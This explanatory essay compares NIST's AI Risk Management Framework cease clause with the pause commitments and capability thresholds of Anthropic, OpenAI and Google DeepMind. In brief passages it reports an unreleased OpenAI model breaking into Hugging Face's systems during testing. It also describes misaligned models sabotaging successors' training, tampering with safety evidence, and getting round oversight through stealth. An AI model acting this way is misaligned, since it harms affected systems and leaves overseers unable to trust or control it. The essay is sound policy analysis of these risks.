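# When to stop building or releasing an AI system: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the pause commitments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

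## The four documents and what they are for

Four published documents set out conditions under which an organisation should stop building an artificial intelligence (AI) system or hold it back from use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government standards agency within the Department of Commerce, issued its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The other three documents come from companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that makes the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. None of the four began as law, although legislators have since drawn on the company policies.

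### Who each document addresses

Congress directed NIST to produce the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the agency drew on three workshops and public comments on two drafts to write it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system as any machine that, given certain objectives, produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs that affect a real or virtual environment. This definition covers credit-scoring programs as well as chatbots. The framework is meant for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use such systems. The harms it covers range from the loss of one person's civil liberties to damage to the planet.

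Most of the document describes a method, which NIST divides into four functions: govern (settle who is responsible), map (establish where and how people will use the system), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them). Only one sentence, the cease clause, covers stopping. In it, NIST calls for development and deployment to cease when an AI system's negative risks are unacceptable. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable according to its risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its aims, within the laws and sector rules that already apply.

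Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote only for their own organisation, and only about its strongest models and the gravest harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risk, with existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, but gives no such figures. Google's framework concerns severe risks from high-impact capabilities and leaves other risks to the company's AI Principles, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

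The NIST framework covers many more organizations and kinds of harm than the company policies do. Suppose a city finds that its benefits-screening software is wrongly cutting off families who then cannot buy food. This is severe harm already occurring, which NIST lists as grounds for stopping. It is far below the threshold in all three company policies, and those policies don't apply to the city.

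The three companies' lists of dangers overlap but differ. All three include help with chemical or biological weapons, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for cyberattacks. Anthropic's current table of thresholds omits cyberattacks but includes misaligned systems (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in positions where sabotage could do lasting damage. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation of people's beliefs on an exploratory basis. OpenAI removed the related subject of persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm.

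The policies also matter outside the companies. Anthropic's was the first of its kind. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They add that such frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The companies address those laws in separate documents. OpenAI (2026), for instance, published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as the new document's foundation. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for California's law.

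### From training to release

The term "frontier model" usually means a model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Google, according to Rijo, instead defines it as one whose general capabilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. Versions from the same foundational training run count as one model.

Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changing the weights step by step until the outputs improve. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers adjust the weights to strengthen whatever led to success. Dangerous abilities can appear at either stage, before anyone outside the company has seen the model. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's controls, so all three companies treat the theft of weights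 as a danger in itself.

Release, or external deployment, means giving outsiders access through an app, a programming interface or published weights. A model can be released more than once. OpenAI's framework also applies to a significant change in how an existing model is available, such as letting customers train it further, if the change makes the earlier safety assessment outdated.

Internal deployment is the company's own use of a model, whether or not it later releases the model. A rule that applied only to release would miss much of the risk, because developers use their newest models for real work, including work on the next model. Anthropic expects sabotage by misaligned systems to become a danger first inside the major AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. Testing can also cause harm. During a test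 in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic apply their policies to some internal use. OpenAI includes agentic systems (models that carry out long tasks with tools, largely by themselves) that only its staff use, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. Anthropic includes internal models in its Risk Reports, the public assessments it issues every three to six months, when it judges that their risks significantly exceed those it has already reported. At a minimum, it includes any model it is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

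Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model. To protect against malicious users, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen questions and answers with classifiers (smaller models that flag dangerous content), limit access to trusted customers, and pay outsiders to find ways round these defences. Such filters help less against a misaligned model. For that case, OpenAI lists other options, including human and automated oversight of the model's actions, and restricted permissions that leave the model unable to carry out the harm.

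Residual risk is the risk left after treatment, a definition NIST takes from an international standard. NIST describes risk itself as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. A filter that blocks most requests for help with a weapon makes an attack less likely but no less deadly if it happens, so a very capable model may still carry high residual risk even with a good filter. OpenAI requires an assessment of residual risk before it deploys a model that has reached one of its thresholds. Anthropic commits to analysing, for each threat, the risk left after its own measures. Neither company gives a number above which residual risk is too high.

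### If-then commitments

The company policies grew out of the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer will either have specified safeguards in place or stop. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, the developer might need both misuse filters and strong protection of the model's weights. The developer describes the dangerous ability in advance, as a capability threshold, and tests new models for it. If a model reaches the threshold before the matching safeguards are ready, the developer delays the release or pauses training.

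Anthropic's first policy paired levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model that reaches High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development.

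Such a commitment appeals partly because people can accept it without agreeing about the future. A manager who thinks that AI help with bioweapons is decades away and a colleague who expects it next year can both agree to it, since it requires action only if the ability appears. But the commitment then depends heavily on judging correctly whether the ability has appeared. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to use it. The developer also has a motive to find that a model is still some way from a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy, since declaring a threshold crossed would have brought very burdensome measures or even a pause.

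Even an honest tester may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it introduced version 3.0 of the policy, withdrawing its general commitment to pause and keeping narrower ones that depend partly on what competitors do.

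NIST's clause on when to stop is also conditional, but it depends on the risk itself. NIST doesn't specify which abilities to test for or which safeguards would be enough.

### Versions and dates

The companies revise their policies often, and a statement that was true of one edition may be false of the next.

| Document | First edition | Later editions | Latest confirmed edition |
|---|---|---|---|
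| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 1.0, January 2023 | none confirmed | 1.0, January 2023 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, 19 September 2023 | 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026) | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, 18 December 2023 | rewrite announced 18 August 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 |
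| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, 17 May 2024 | 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

NIST works at the slowest pace. It planned to formally review its framework, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028.

Anthropic has revised its policy fastest, publishing five versions between late February and early July 2026. Version 2.0 had already loosened the original scheme by replacing fixed tests with a general duty to show that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, and by lengthening the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Version 3.0 completely rewrote the policy and introduced the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. The four updates since then are smaller, though some matter for stopping. In version 3.1, Anthropic made explicit that it may pause even where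 the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 revised the threshold for automated research again. It also reduced the group guaranteed access to the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

Google DeepMind's latest confirmed text is version 3.1, which Rijo found was still the newest edition listed on 23 September 2026. This version added a lower tier of warning levels, for harm that is significant but not severe, and a description of the company's internal governance.

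OpenAI's framework is less settled. OpenAI (2023) introduced the first edition as a "living document". Sixteen months later, the company replaced it with version 2, which dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels and made AI self-improvement a separate category. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it disclosed that it was rewriting the framework, a step that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked to Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the document no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

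The old framework stayed in use for at least some weeks after that. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level and linked to the April 2025 edition, version 2, as the authority. In that edition, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The link suggests that Astra reached it before OpenAI adopted an update. Whether OpenAI adopted the successor later in the autumn is unconfirmed, so version 2 remains the text for judging its decisions that summer.

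All four documents provide in some form for holding back an AI system, but they differ on the terms. The trigger can be a judgement about risk or an ability found in testing. The stop can apply to release alone, or to internal deployment and training as well. The documents also differ on whether a developer may continue because a rival is proceeding with weaker safeguards, who can order and lift a stop, and whether anyone outside the company can enforce the commitment once keeping it becomes expensive.

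## What the NIST clause says

The cease clause is in section 1.2.3 of NIST's framework, on prioritising risks. NIST first warns against attempting to eliminate negative risk entirely, because some failures will happen anyway and trying to prevent them all wastes resources. It then advises organisations to treat their highest risks most urgently and thoroughly, and the cease clause follows as the extreme case.

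Under the NIST clause, if an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST gives three examples of such cases: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present.

### Phrase by phrase

NIST needs the word "negative" because it counts opportunities as well as threats among the possible consequences of an AI system. The word "levels" makes the condition depend on the amount of risk, so NIST doesn't rule out any type of system or particular ability. NIST doesn't say to whom the risk must be unacceptable, and a company, its regulator and the people its system affects may well disagree. It also doesn't say in the clause whether benefits count. A diagnostic tool that harms ten patients presents the same negative risk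 whether it helps thousands of others or nobody.

NIST introduces its examples with "such as", so the list is open. "Imminent" impacts have not happened yet, so somebody has to predict them, and NIST doesn't say how near or how likely they must be. Noticing severe harms that are "actually occurring" takes only good enough monitoring. The third example, that catastrophic risks are "present", is the hardest to apply. NIST defines risk by likelihood as well as severity, so a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster could still be a low level of risk, but it gives no probability at which the example begins to apply. A literal reading, in which any chance of catastrophe above zero counts, would halt most work on frontier models, whose developers wrote their policies because they think such risks are possible.

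The word "should" makes the clause a recommendation. The whole framework is voluntary, so a company that doesn't stop breaks no NIST rule, though a law that refers to the framework might give the clause more force. "Should" is still stronger than the wording of some of NIST's other advice. For high-priority risks in general, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which details the framework's four functions, lists responses that an organisation "can" choose from: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. The cease clause does not offer a list of options like this.

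Under the clause, both development and deployment should cease, so withdrawing a product while continuing to build a similar successor would not satisfy the wording. However, repairing a model is also development, so a complete ban would leave the organisation with no way to reduce the risk. NIST presumably means to exempt repairs but doesn't say so.

A stop must happen "in a safe manner" because switching a system off can do harm too. If a hospital relies on software to order its emergency queue, switching it off with no replacement could injure patients. NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework, suggests actions for each function. *Manage*, its page on the last function, recommends backup systems and a standard procedure for taking a system out of operation, temporarily or permanently. It also advises organisations to preserve the evidence and look for the root cause. It sets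 no deadline, so a company could keep profiting from a system while shutting it down slowly in the name of safety.

The stop lasts "until risks can be sufficiently managed", so it is a suspension, though it may turn out to be permanent. NIST does not define "sufficiently", but it most naturally means that the risk is back within the limit it exceeded. "Can be" is looser than "are", since an organisation might argue that it is able to manage a risk before it has done so. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations set criteria for returning repaired components to service and retire those that cannot meet them.

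### From risk tolerance to a decision

The meaning of "unacceptable" depends on section 1.2.2, where NIST declines to prescribe a risk tolerance and defers to existing law and sector rules. Where none exist, NIST says organisations should define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own, but it doesn't define "reasonable".

Organisations use the four functions to turn this tolerance into a decision. In the map function, according to NIST, an organisation determines and documents its tolerance (outcome Map 1.5). It also learns enough about the setting to make an initial "go/no-go" decision, possibly before it has built anything. It then tests the system, and to achieve Measure 2.6 it must demonstrate that the system it is about to deploy is safe, that the residual negative risk does not exceed the tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. Under Manage 1.1, it determines whether the system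 achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. Under Manage 2.4, it needs a working way to deactivate a system already in use that departs from its intended use, and people who know that deactivating it is their job. Organisations may take the functions in another order, or adopt only some of the outcomes.

Measure 2.6 is the closest the framework comes to a formula. A system isn't ready to deploy if its residual risk exceeds the risk tolerance. This test applies to a system "to be deployed", and the framework has no equivalent test for a model still in training, although the cease clause also covers development.

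The Playbook's advice on Manage 1.1 contains no threshold. NIST calls it standard practice to formally weigh a system's negative risks against its benefits and to ask whether AI is an appropriate solution. The Playbook suggests drawing on test results and tracking both risks and benefits after deployment. The decision therefore takes benefits into account, although the cease clause doesn't mention them.

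NIST gives more pointed advice under Map 1.5 in *Map*, another Playbook page. It suggests that an organisation identify a maximum risk tolerance, above which it will not deploy a system or will retire it early. Go/no-go decisions may take stakeholders' feedback into account but should remain independent of stakeholders' financial and reputational interests. That is a demanding standard for a company whose revenue depends on its next model. NIST adds that the organisation may consider a "no-go" if mapping the risk is prohibitively difficult.

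The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, puts this advice more plainly in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*. It reads the map function as a recommendation to decommission AI systems, or stop deploying them, when they exceed the organisation's maximum risk tolerance. EPIC's reading makes the rule firm, but each organisation still sets its own limit. The rule is also optional. NIST says the Playbook is neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in full, and that organisations can use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

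In July 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a supplement to the framework for chatbots, image generators and similar systems. A profile, in NIST's usage, applies the framework's functions to a particular setting or technology, based on the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. One of the Generative AI Profile's suggested actions is to devise a plan for halting the development or deployment of a generative system that poses unacceptable negative risk. This adds preparation to the cease clause. A company that has planned a halt knows beforehand which customers depend on the model and what will replace it. However, the profile gives no figure for unacceptable risk, so the company itself decides when the risk is high enough to use the plan.

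### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that tells people how to repair gas and electrical appliances at home. With all safeguards in place, it causes an estimated 2 severe injuries per 100,000 uses. No regulation sets a limit. Two firms are considering offering the assistant to their customers. Firm A's documented tolerance is 1 severe injury per 100,000 uses, and firm B's is 5.

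At Measure 2.6, firm A finds that the residual risk of 2 exceeds its tolerance of 1, so at Manage 1.1 it determines that deployment should not proceed. Firm B finds that the same risk is below its tolerance of 5 and goes ahead. Both firms have followed the framework. If their customers use the assistant 10 million times a year, the estimate implies 200 severe injuries annually. Firm A would have accepted up to 100, and firm B would accept up to 500.

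Firm A can still change its answer by improving the system. If it adds a human check that prevents 60% of the injuries, the rate falls to 0.8 per 100,000, which is within its tolerance. It could also leave the assistant as it is and raise its tolerance to 3. NIST expects tolerances to change over time, and the Playbook suggests recalibrating them regularly. A firm that documents its tolerance would have a record of the change, but NIST doesn't ask the firm to publish it.

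The estimate may be too weak to support either decision. Suppose it comes from a simulated trial of 100,000 uses in which the assistant's advice would have caused 2 injuries. If injuries are rare and independent of each other, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7.2 per 100,000. Both firms' limits lie inside that range, so the trial doesn't show whether the risk is above or below either one. A trial ten times as large, with 20 injuries, would narrow the interval to between 1.2 and 3.1, which is enough to show that the risk is above firm A's limit and below firm B's. NIST recommends reporting the uncertainty of such measurements but doesn't say how much certainty is enough. Since Measure 2.6 requires a firm to demonstrate that the risk is within tolerance, firm B is responsible for running the larger trial.

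### Whether the examples set a floor

Firm B's system also injures 200 people a year, so severe harms are "actually occurring", which NIST names as a case of unacceptable risk. Firm B has to stop if NIST's examples apply whatever a firm's own risk tolerance, but it may carry on if they only illustrate what organisations tend to find unacceptable.

The wording favours reading the examples as a floor that applies whatever the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST presents them as cases of unacceptable risk and attaches no proviso about the organisation's own view. If tolerance decided everything, the examples would be redundant. NIST also requires a tolerance to be "reasonable", which implies that some are not, and the examples are the best evidence of which ones it had in mind. Measure 2.6 lists safety and staying within tolerance as separate conditions. The Playbook lists several grounds for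 deactivating a system besides a breach of tolerance, including an impending risk that the organisation cannot mitigate in time.

However, NIST states in section 1.2.2 that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, and reading the clause as a floor would make it do so. NIST also lists acceptance among the possible responses to risks that an organisation has rated high priority, which would be odd if the gravest risks could never be accepted. Someone must also judge whether an impact is "significant" or a harm "severe", and in the sentence just before the clause, NIST leaves it to the organisation to determine which of its risks are highest.

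A strict floor would also produce some bad results. Suppose people who repair appliances from printed manuals suffer 8 severe injuries per 100,000 repairs. The assistant would then prevent three-quarters of those injuries, so switching it off would increase injuries. NIST recognises the need for this kind of comparison when it says that systems meant to augment or replace human activity require some baseline for measuring risk, though it warns that such baselines are difficult to set.

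The most defensible reading is that the clause sets a narrow minimum standard. An organisation cannot coherently say that its system poses a catastrophic risk, at a probability worth worrying about, and also call that risk acceptable, though it can dispute whether its system poses such a risk. The standard is weak for severe harms at a low rate, such as firm B's, because almost any widely used technology injures someone and NIST says at the start of the same section that eliminating all risk is unrealistic. Even so, the examples mean that firm B can no longer just point to its own tolerance of 5. It needs evidence about the injuries and about what would happen without the assistant, which outsiders can check more easily than a company's appetite for risk.

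### The objection that the clause guides nobody

On one view, the NIST clause is a truism, since it amounts to saying that a company should stop when it thinks it should. An unwilling company can set its risk tolerance so high that it never meets the condition, and the clause adds little for a company already willing to stop.

NIST says that acceptable risk depends on the setting. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could be lethal in a hospital, so a single numerical limit for all AI systems would be wrong for most of them. NIST adds that organisations differ in their priorities and resources, that many sectors already have their own criteria, and that governments, businesses and academics are still debating how to trade harms against benefits. It also warns that experts lack agreed and reliable ways to measure AI risk, that laboratory results may not hold in real use, and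 that organisations can game a metric.

This is a good reason not to set a universal number, but a poor reason to omit one for the worst cases. NIST could have left tolerance open for film recommenders and still said how probable a catastrophe must be before work stops. NIST also concedes that, until organisations have better ways to set a tolerance, frameworks like its own may be hard to apply in some settings. Frontier models are a strong candidate. The companies have tried to fill this gap with capability thresholds.

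OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months after NIST issued the framework. *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* (2023), from the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy organisation, was an early comparison of OpenAI's preparations with NIST's four functions. It examined whether a system is good enough to release, a decision that comes before any stop. It did not discuss the cease clause or suggest that OpenAI had used the framework.

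OpenAI had done much of what NIST describes. It chose areas of concern from past harms and its own sense of what might matter, which corresponds to mapping. More than 50 outside experts then probed the model for failures, and OpenAI ran some numerical tests on categories such as hate speech. To manage the failures found, OpenAI trained the model further on human ratings of its answers. Failures remained in the released model, which would still, for example, write a program on request that calculated a person's attractiveness from gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for more dangerous abilities, called the testing so far insufficient.

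The Federation of American Scientists could not establish whether all this was adequate, because NIST's guidance lacked concrete standards for deciding. Manage 1.1 was a particular problem because it calls for a judgement on whether a system achieves its intended purpose, and the makers of a large language model don't expect to know all its uses when they release it. The map function had a similar problem, because the relevant context for GPT-4 was too vast to establish except in very abstract terms. NIST also advises developers to evaluate the costs of failure "regularly" when making go/no-go decisions, but doesn't say how often, or what cost is too high.

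A developer of a general-purpose model has neither of the two numbers used in the repair assistant example. It can't give a single rate of harm per use when one user wants a poem and the next wants help with a pathogen, and no single tolerance suits both. The Federation also reported a much stricter standard from Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, who argued that regulators should make companies prove that a system will do no harm before they release it. This would set the threshold at zero, which neither GPT-4 nor the repair assistant could meet.

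The Federation nonetheless called NIST's refusal to prescribe risk tolerance a feature, since nothing stops a developer from exceeding the apparent minimum. That is true, but it helps only with developers who want to do more. But the Federation also asked Congress for more money for NIST's work on frontier systems, and asked NIST for stricter guidance, concrete metrics and shared facilities for testing models that regulators could later build on.

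So the objection is largely right about companies determined to continue, but the clause has some use for others. A firm that writes down its risk tolerance before testing will find it harder to explain a later change, and an engineer who wants to halt a project can cite a government agency in support. Both effects depend on someone other than the project's sponsors seeing the documents.

### The revision of the framework

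The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The cease clause contains no such references, so NIST could remove them without changing the clause.

NIST has since posted an undated notice on its website that a revised version is in progress and that it will update the Playbook afterwards. The notice gives no timetable. Below the notice, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of the framework's opening part, repeats the cease clause word for word, but in section 1.1.3 instead of 1.2.3.

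NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's long-standing topic page on AI, under a new title. The page, which NIST last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. It also links to a concept note for a further profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, so NIST is still building on the framework while revising it.

Some of the new work may make the phrase "in a safe manner" more concrete. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a workshop that more than 400 people attended in May. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and the incidents include attacks on such systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's key areas for future work include updating its cybersecurity incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of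 a model's developers, deployers and users.

As of early December 2026, no revised framework has been confirmed, and the clause still has its January 2023 wording. NIST could change the clause's meaning without rewording it, by revising section 1.2.2. If the new section set limits on risk tolerance, or no longer required a tolerance to be reasonable, that would change what counts as unacceptable risk and therefore when an organisation should stop.

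## What triggers a stop

NIST's trigger is a judgement that an AI system poses more risk than the organisation can accept. The three companies' policies instead set requirements that apply once a model has a dangerous ability, even if nobody has yet tried to misuse it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists such capability thresholds first among the features that twelve developers' policies share.

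The companies chose their thresholds by starting with a harm and working back to the abilities that would make it possible, so they made part of the risk judgement before the model existed. NIST leaves the whole judgement until an organisation has a particular system and use in mind.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI bases its thresholds on severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses). Under version 2 of its framework (April 2025), it tracks a type of ability only if it meets five conditions: the ability could plausibly lead to harm, the harm would be severe, tests can measure the ability, the harm would be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

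OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three categories of capability. A model reaches High when it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical when it could open a new kind of route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
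| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

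A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, and write working attacks that exploit them. It must do this without human intervention, for flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. Breaking into one well-defended system with a new strategy might therefore be enough, although finding flaws in only one system would not.

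OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. It decides beforehand which scores, called indicative thresholds, would suggest that a model may have reached a capability level. It aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what the model can do. A group of OpenAI leaders then reviews the results and can ask experts to investigate further. The finding reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so a high score alone doesn't establish that the model has reached the level.

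### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path if nobody added safeguards. Version 3.1 has five such levels.

Three levels concern misuse. A model reaches the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. It reaches the cyber level if it gives that much help with high-impact cyberattacks. It reaches the harmful manipulation level, which is exploratory, if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm on the same scale.

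The other two critical levels concern AI research. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress substantially faster than historical rates. An equally capable model would not reach the acceleration level if Google had not used it for AI development, and no model can reach it until the acceleration has already begun.

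In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, with two tracked capability levels. One repeats the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear level with this lower degree of harm. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own circumstances and can get round basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

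A member of the GovAI team welcomed the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* because they lead Google to manage risks before they become severe. The commentator complained that Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice, although this is the only difference between the two weapons levels. The commentator also called the stealth level "notably vague", said Google doesn't indicate which tests would decide it, and thought it was arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

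Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to any of these critical levels. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses it more closely and draws up a response plan. The plan usually means adding safeguards, but if the model is still far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but an outsider who saw only that it had moved could not tell whether Google was correcting it or putting off an awkward finding.

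If a model has reached none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) lists four thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one of them depends on how people use a model.

The threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons applies to AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The threshold for novel weapons applies to AI that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets the team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The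 baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse.

The third threshold, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, depends on both what the systems can do and how they are used. The systems must be moderately capable of subterfuge and of pursuing goals by themselves. People must also rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets, so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The same model could meet this threshold at an AI company that lets it write most of the code but not at a firm that uses it to summarise meetings.

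The fourth threshold covers automated research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons and AI as examples, but for now it tests only for AI research.

Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deliberately not as any statute defines it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on legal compliance, likewise warns that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. A risk could therefore be catastrophic in law but fall outside the company's own policy. Anthropic doesn't quantify catastrophic risk and Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm, so only OpenAI has a stated minimum.

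### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic will consider its automated-research threshold crossed on either of two grounds, one about cost and the other about speed.

The cost ground requires models that could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which means within a factor of 5. If those people cost $1 billion a year, the models would have to do all of their work for at most $5 billion a year. Models that could do only 95% of the work would not qualify, however little they cost.

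Such cheap but incomplete automation might still speed up research enough to meet the criterion based on speed. That criterion applies only if Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Anthropic defines double the rate as two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power. Over two normal years, this compounds to 9 × 9 = 81, so double the rate means about 81-fold growth in one year, rather than 2 × 9 = 18. Effective computing power would then double about every 1.9 months instead of every 3.8.

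Whether a company crosses the threshold depends on what caused the faster progress as well as on its speed. A company that reached 81-fold growth by buying 27 times as much computing power, while its algorithms still improved threefold, would not cross it, because the rate doubled through spending. The company probably would cross it if its computing power grew threefold and AI researchers made its algorithms 27 times as efficient. Real cases are likely to combine both causes. Anthropic also warns that making researchers twice as productive is not the same as doubling the rate of progress, since doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double how fast it advances.

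Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) and has revised it repeatedly. Version 2.1 (March 2025) split it into the ability to automate entry-level research and the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. In version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic compared the rate of progress only with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research. This comparison can show a speed-up even when progress is no faster than before. For example, suppose that the easy discoveries have run out and researchers without AI could now achieve only threefold growth a year, but AI tools bring this back up to its earlier level of ninefold. The rate is double what it would have been without AI, because ninefold growth equals two successive threefold increases.

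In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that a case like this should not count, because whatever was slowing research down might keep cancelling out the help from AI, leaving no strong grounds to expect acceleration. Progress must now be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models when AI contributed little. In the example, that means 81-fold growth. Anthropic also used to ask whether the trend, if it continued, "could" lead to even greater acceleration, and now asks whether this "seems likely". It says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that speed up the work again, and that this has been hard to define in measurable terms.

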